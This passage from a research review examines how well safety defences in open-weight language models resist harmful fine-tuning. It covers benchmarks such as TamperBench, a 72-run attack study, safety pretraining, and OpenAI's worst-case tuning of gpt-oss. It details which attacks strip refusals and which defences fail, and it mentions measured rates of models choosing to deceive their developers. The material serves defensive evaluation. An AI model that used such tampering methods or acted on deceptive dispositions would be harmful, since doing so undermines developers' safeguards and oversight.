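Under plain gradient descent, such a change acts like giving different weights different learning rates. If the constant is 10, the enlarged weights learn as if their rate were 100 times lower, and the reduced weights as if theirs were 100 times higher. The model as a whole may learn faster or slower than before, depending on the constant.

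The researchers trained each version on 1,172 questions from WMDP-bio for 293 updates and kept another 100 questions for testing. The table gives averages over three runs, each with the training questions in a different order, except in the last column, which gives a median.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on test questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
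| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions. The opposite rescaling made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance to fine-tuning once evaluators account for scaling.

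The experiment is too small to show that this conclusion holds widely. The rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one on the test questions, though with only 100 questions that gap could be chance. Also, only the filtered model got a helpful rescaling. An attacker could try to speed up either model, so the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. All the runs used one optimizer, one learning rate and one budget of 293 updates, far short of the 10,000 steps in the original attack. The researchers limit their finding to these runs and this budget, and accept that filtering can still be useful.

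It is also unclear what the filtered model learned. It had scored 39.9 per cent on the full set of questions in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, so it seems to have gained about 14 points. Its fine-tuning data did not contain these questions, so it cannot have memorised the answers from the attack. It may have drawn on general biology that the filter left in place. But the full set includes the 405 questions that models can answer without reading them, so it may also have become better at spotting likely answers.

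The result exposes a measurement problem, because the number of fine-tuning steps an attack needs depends on how the model's weights are parameterised, and an attacker can choose a different parameterisation. Evaluators who already search over learning rates would also have to search over rescalings of the weights and report the fastest attack they find.

Rescaling a model's weights changes how fast the model learns. A biologist's choice of scale also affects how evolvable a trait looks, but it doesn't change how the population evolves.

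### Can pretraining make harmful dispositions remote?

Filtering seems to work much less well against harmful tendencies than against harmful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion weights from an earlier project, one pretrained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was on average only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples, and it was much easier to manipulate with prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. The researchers suggest that developers can filter out scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can become abusive or willing to comply with harmful requests without learning rare facts.

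Other teams have therefore tried adding text that supports good behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), describes models with 6.9 billion weights whose pretraining data differed only in its text about AI. About 1 per cent of some models' data consisted of synthetic articles, stories and textbook chapters about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The researchers gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers.

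| Pretraining data | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect carried over to scenarios that the documents had not covered, and it persisted after ordinary safety training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples lowered scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points on average.

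Tice and colleagues tested whether the effect would last by fine-tuning the finished models on 728 million tokens of harmless programming and multiple-choice data. Misalignment stayed about the same throughout, with no sign of the return to pretrained behaviour that elasticity predicts. But it also stayed about the same in the other models, so the added documents do not seem to explain this stability.

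The results were less encouraging in a test with harmful data, where models with the good examples were no better protected against emergent misalignment. This test is closer to the attack that matters here than fine-tuning on programming tasks is.

The timing results also raise doubts about how hard the disposition is to remove. After safety training, models chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time if the good examples had appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2 per cent if they had appeared only in the last 1 per cent. Developers could therefore add the examples by training an existing model further. But if half a billion tokens at the end of pretraining can instil most of the disposition, a similar amount of opposing text might remove it.

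Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when models with 1.7 billion weights began training on a different mixture, which included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger and dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. The models started on this material at the beginning of pretraining, after 20 per cent, after 60 per cent or never. The models that trained only on safe text were the least safe at the end of pretraining. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, those that had started at 20 per cent kept their safety best under ordinary use. Starting earlier also meant seeing more safety data, but more data did not consistently make the models safer, so timing itself seems to matter.

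Combining several kinds of safety data in pretraining may also help. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) suppressed refusals by editing models' activations. They found that models pretrained with such a combination kept more of their refusals than models with refusal training alone.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest models in this line of work, with up to 110 billion weights. The researchers trained them on up to a billion tokens of documents about alignment during midtraining, a late stage of pretraining. The documents could steer a model's motivation in simple settings. But when the researchers wanted a model to follow several rules, it robustly learned only those demonstrated in the midtraining or later training data. They conclude that public evidence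 does not yet justify confidence that midtraining can solve the central problems of aligning powerful AI.

How well a model's good behaviour persists under deliberately harmful fine-tuning is the most direct measure of how hard it is to give the model a harmful disposition. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for a range of beneficial traits makes its good behaviour more persistent under both harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning. That training comes after pretraining, so the result doesn't show whether documents in the pretraining data could have the same effect.

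## Tests of many defences under one protocol

Developers usually choose their own attacks, models and harmfulness scores when they test a defence, so their results are hard to compare. Two studies from 2026 each tested many defences against one set of attacks. In both, nearly every defended model became harmful without losing much ability. Neither study measured how easily the defended models learn new legitimate tasks.

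### How TamperBench looks for the worst case

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a shared collection of attacks, defences and tests. They applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights, and tampered with each in nine ways. Two of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless passages from books, to imitate accidental damage. Six fine-tuned it on harmful examples. The last disturbed the model's internal representation of a prompt without changing its weights.

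For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, a search program made 40 attempts with different settings, each lasting at most 1,024 steps. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The researchers measured ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with ten options per question. They kept the most harmful attempt in which the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its original MMLU-Pro score.

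The MMLU-Pro score is a fair proxy for the abilities a model already has, though a single test could miss losses elsewhere. When the score fell by at least 10 per cent, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and programming each fell by as much in 79 to 89 per cent of cases.

The worst case exceeded 0.74 in every model and was between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples was nearly as effective as the most effective attack, averaging 0.82 across the models with all the weights and 0.81 with adapters, compared with 0.84.

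Small models had somewhat lower scores, mainly because they were less capable. After malicious attacks, the pretrained Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion version 0.84. They refused about equally often (12 and 10 per cent), but the small model's harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. Larger models were no safer, and in a shorter search using 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

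### The defended versions of Llama-3

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that defence developers had released. One used TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, and another used circuit breaking. A third used ReFAT, which simulates the removal of refusals during training, and a fourth used LAT, which trains against perturbed activations. The fifth used CRL, which pushes the activations for different harmful requests close together so that the model can't answer them in detail.

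CRL had almost no effect on malicious attacks, with a worst case of 0.87 against 0.88 for the undefended model. It did reduce accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, after which the CRL model averaged 0.26 for harmfulness and the undefended model 0.35. After malicious attacks, the ReFAT, LAT and circuit-breaking models refused about as rarely as the undefended model.

TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, the largest reduction of the five. After malicious attacks, its model still refused 38 per cent of harmful requests on average, compared with 10 per cent for the undefended model. But before the attacks, the TAR model scored only 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because the TAR model often wrote out an answer without giving its letter. When a language model graded the answers by their content, the score rose to 24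 per cent, still far below the other models' scores.

This low starting point also affects the worst-case result, because the 10 per cent limit is relative to each model's own score before the attack. An attacked TAR model passed if it still scored about 16 per cent on a test where guessing scores 10 per cent. A successful attacker would have a compliant model with little knowledge, and could do better by downloading the undefended version.

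Hossain and colleagues also reimplemented seven defences and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, models defended with Booster, CRL, SDD or RSN-Tune (which retrains only the neurons most involved in safety) had average harmfulness scores after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR reduced that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

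The remaining two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 40 per cent to between 7 and 9 per cent, yet harmfulness after attacks averaged at least 0.70. CTRL's method may not have caused the drop in its scores, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data led to a similar drop.

These defences ran with the default settings from their original papers, and several were designed to resist weaker attacks. The researchers therefore also tried a weak adapter attack of at most 64 steps, with 2 per cent harmful data, and searched for the best defence settings against it. With tuning, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength adapter attack, every version, tuned or untuned, still reached at least 0.82. Booster may therefore be useful to a company that runs a fine-tuning service and screens out most harmful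 data, but it offers little protection once the weights are public.

### Opposite effects of post-training

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, including safety training. TamperBench does not consistently show that post-training makes harmful behaviour harder to reach, or that it makes no difference once an attacker has overwritten it. The table gives average harmfulness after malicious attacks, as scored by a second judge that the researchers used to check the first.

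| Model | Pretrained only | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 billion weights | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Post-trained Llama models ended up more harmful than their pretrained versions, while post-trained Qwen models ended up less harmful. Scores from the original judge followed the same pattern, though the differences were very small for the larger Llama models.

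The pretrained and post-trained Llama models with 8 billion parameters refused equally often after an attack, but the post-trained one wrote slightly more specific and convincing harmful answers, probably because it was better at following instructions. The post-trained Qwen model with 4 billion parameters refused more often than its pretrained version (15 per cent against 9) and gave poorer answers when it complied. Alibaba has not published the details of Qwen's safety training, so outsiders cannot easily tell which part of it helped.

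### Fifteen defences and four kinds of objective

Zloczower and colleagues first sorted 15 defences by what each is meant to do to an attacker. Twelve are "anchoring" defences, which try to stop fine-tuning from making the model harmful. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, are meant to make the model useless if it becomes harmful. The researchers then found that the 15 training objectives reduce to four templates.

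| Template | What the developer trains for | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Robust region | Safe and useful behaviour under any disturbance up to a set size | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | Activations on harmful text that are no use for producing harmful answers | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | A chosen outcome after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA |
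| Coupling | Loss of general ability whenever harmful training makes progress | SEAM, SDD |

The look-ahead objective has the form

$$L_{align}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'),$$

where $L_{align}$ keeps the released model safe and useful, $\theta'$ is the set of weights after the simulated attack, and $R$ is a penalty on the result. The same formula can serve opposite aims. For TAR's refusal defence, $R$ is low when the attacked model still prefers to refuse. For CTRAP it is low when the attacked model can no longer hold an ordinary conversation.

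The robust-region objective replaces the simulated attack with the worst disturbance $\delta$ in a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{align}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta),$$

where $L_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks. Suppose that $\Delta$ contains every weight change of length 1 or less. If each step of an attack moves the weights by 0.01 in roughly the same direction, the attack leaves the protected region after about 100 steps.

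Zloczower and colleagues argue that all four templates share this weakness. Each one protects the model only against an attacker who stays within certain limits, such as a maximum disturbance or a fixed number of steps, and nothing enforces the protection after release. An attacker who keeps training will eventually exceed those limits.

This is a good reason to expect erosion, but it doesn't prove that a defence protects only against what its training objective covers. Henderson and colleagues simulated only 16 attack steps in MLAC, but their block on gender prediction held against attacks of up to 1,000 steps. Experiments are needed to measure how far a defence extends beyond its training.

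### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD, which cover every template except information removal. They applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B, and attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run trained adapters on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps. The attacks used no special tricks, so any weakening of the defences came from continued training alone.

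Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. The rise averaged 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs it began during the first pass over the data, at about the same point as in the undefended models. Many of the defences therefore did little even to delay the rise.

A rise in harmfulness since release shows only that a defence is imperfect. How much the defence helped depends on how harmful an undefended model becomes under the same attack. The defences made practically no difference on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the undefended model reached a harmfulness of 0.528 and the six defended ones finished between 0.515 and 0.527.

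Some attacked models became more capable. With Vaccine, Llama-2's harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest rate, and its average score on four ability tests rose from 45.1 to 53.7 per cent.

The ability scores matter most for CTRAP, which is supposed to make a harmful model collapse. The CTRAP version of Zephyr reached a harmfulness of 0.521 at the highest rate and lost about 13 per cent of its starting ability, which is far from a collapse. The loss is slightly too large for the attack to count as a success under TamperBench's 10 per cent limit, although the two studies used different ability tests.

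Each run in the study used a single random seed and the same order of examples, so the study can't show how much the results vary by chance. The ability tests contained only 600 questions, and the researchers had also used them to choose settings for four of the defences. SAM-unlearning was meant to suppress hazardous knowledge, so the researchers had to adapt it to protect refusals. Neither this study nor TamperBench tested SEAM, SpecDef, PATCHER or BECON.

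### The exception: VAA on Zephyr

One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr. Harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any of the 21 points measured, at any learning rate tested.

In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) developed VAA after noticing that fine-tuning undoes some refusals much sooner than others. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on ordinary instructions mixed with 10 per cent harmful data and recorded which of its original safety examples it began to answer harmfully. When they changed the task or the share of harmful data, largely the same examples failed.

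VAA sorts the safety examples into a vulnerable and an invulnerable group, then repeats the safety training. At each step it tends to pick the group on which the model is doing worse. For group $i$ with loss $\ell_i$, it minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_i(\theta + \epsilon_i),$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is a small weight change chosen to hurt that group as much as possible. During training $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, so the model first learns to refuse and then learns to keep refusing when its weights move.

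The developers tested VAA in a simulated fine-tuning service, where 10 per cent of each customer's data was harmful. The table shows Llama-2-7B's results after five passes over the data.

| Customer's task | Ordinary safety training: harmful answers / task score | VAA: harmful answers / task score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 32.9% / 91.0% | 20.0% / 91.0% |
| Topics of news stories | 33.1% / 87.4% | 21.1% / 87.4% |
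| School mathematics | 41.6% / 6.8% | 31.1% / 8.6% |
| General instructions | 30.5% / 39.7% | 27.1% / 40.1% |

VAA reduced harmful answers on every task without lowering the task scores, but the reductions were modest. Chen, Han and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not fully prevent the loss of safety.

Against this background, the Zephyr result is surprisingly strong, but VAA also made the model much less able. The VAA model's ability score was 42.5 per cent before the attack, compared with 66.4 for undefended Zephyr, and 37.8 after the attack at the highest rate. The judge scores how useful an answer is for the harmful request, so a weaker model will tend to get a lower harmfulness score for that reason alone.

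Weakness probably doesn't fully explain Zephyr's low harmfulness. The attack at the highest rate left the VAA version of Qwen3 even weaker, yet its harmfulness was still 0.241, more than three times the highest value for Zephyr. VAA may have made Zephyr resistant to harmful fine-tuning, or it may have left a model that is hard to teach anything. An attack with only harmful examples can't distinguish these possibilities. Zloczower and colleagues point out that a longer attack might have broken the defence.

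### Hundreds of steps or thousands

Casper and colleagues compared developers' reported results for their defences with those of outside testers. Papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In outside tests, the best defences have withstood only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning. Those that lasted longest have tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

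The gap between the two figures looks larger than it is because they are in different units. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, so "thousands of examples" and "several hundred steps" can describe the same attack. Tens of thousands of examples would still be well beyond what the outside tests support. The gap is clear for TAR, where both figures are in steps. Its developers first claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps and reduced this to hundreds after an outside test.

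Companies that release open-weight models rarely publish tests of this kind. In a review published in March 2026, Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss described tests in which the developer tampered with the model. A company may do such work without reporting it, as the reviewers note, but people who download its models then have no way of knowing.

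Unlike the academic tests, OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examined how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become in the hands of a skilled attacker with a computing budget of more than a million dollars. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.

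They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The resulting model did slightly better than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on one of the company's own biology tests and worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could significantly help a novice create a known biological threat. On four outside biology tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached "High" in either field.

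This is evidence about the worst that fine-tuning could achieve, not about how hard the safeguards are to remove. Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker could remove them and asked whether the resulting model would be too dangerous to release. Their approach requires no tamper resistance while a model is below that danger threshold. Once a developer's models are above it, the relevant measure is how hard it is to fine-tune them for harmful behaviour.

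### The missing measure of wanted adaptation

Both TamperBench and the 72-run study measured ability with multiple-choice questions, so they tested whether a defended model kept what it already knew, not whether it could learn something new. TamperBench included harmless fine-tuning as a form of accidental damage and measured how harmful the models became rather than what they learned. O'Brien and colleagues also used harmless fine-tuning mainly to see whether their safeguards would survive it.

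Benchmark scores measure a model's current abilities, which may not match how easily it can be adapted to wanted tasks. A defence can damage either one while largely preserving the other. SpecDef left benchmark scores within a percentage point of the original but made ordinary fine-tuning collapse. T-Vaccine cut Llama-3's MMLU-Pro score to about a fifth of its original value, but a T-Vaccine version of Llama-2-7B reached 91.2 per cent accuracy on its task after fine-tuning.

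The difference also appears without any defence. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. After instruction training, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2 per cent worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They found that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so it can improve as a pretrained model while becoming a worse starting point for fine-tuning.

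Some developers report final accuracy after fine-tuning, which is better evidence than a retained score but can hide slow learning. In the VAA experiments, a model with Vaccine had 84.0 per cent accuracy on film reviews after one pass over the data, six points behind a model with ordinary safety training. After five passes it had 89.4 per cent and was only 1.6 points behind. The VAA model showed no delay on this task, with 90.0 per cent after one pass.

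A proper test would measure how much fine-tuning it takes to reach harmful behaviour and to learn wanted tasks, on defended and undefended copies of the same model. The wanted tasks should be ones the undefended model still has to learn, such as turning text into structured data, which *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests. At least one should also be close to the material the defence blocks, such as recognising abusive messages, because a defence is most likely to interfere with tasks like these.

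The threshold for wanted behaviour could be 90 per cent of the improvement the undefended model achieves. Legitimate users can adjust the learning rate and other settings just as attackers can, so the evaluator should search equally hard in every case for the run that reaches the threshold with the least training. Each training budget needs its own run, because training programs often change the learning rate on a schedule that depends on the planned length, and an early point in a long run may understate what a short run could achieve.

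Let $H$ be the lowest cost of reaching the harmful threshold while keeping the model capable, and $W$ the lowest cost of reaching the wanted one while keeping its refusals and existing abilities. The selectivity of a defence is then

$$S = \frac{H_{defended}/H_{undefended}}{W_{defended}/W_{undefended}}.$$

In the invented example near the start, Defence A multiplied both costs by 10, so its selectivity is $10/10 = 1$. Defence B multiplied the wanted cost by only 1.1, so its selectivity is $10/1.1$, or about 9. The evaluator should also report $H$ for the defended model, since a selective defence can still be easy to break.

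Such a test would not take much more compute than researchers' current tests. TamperBench makes 40 attempts at each of eight fine-tuning attacks, or 320 runs per model, and adding three wanted tasks would take 120 more. Even one wanted task would help show whether VAA had made Zephyr hard to corrupt or just hard to train.
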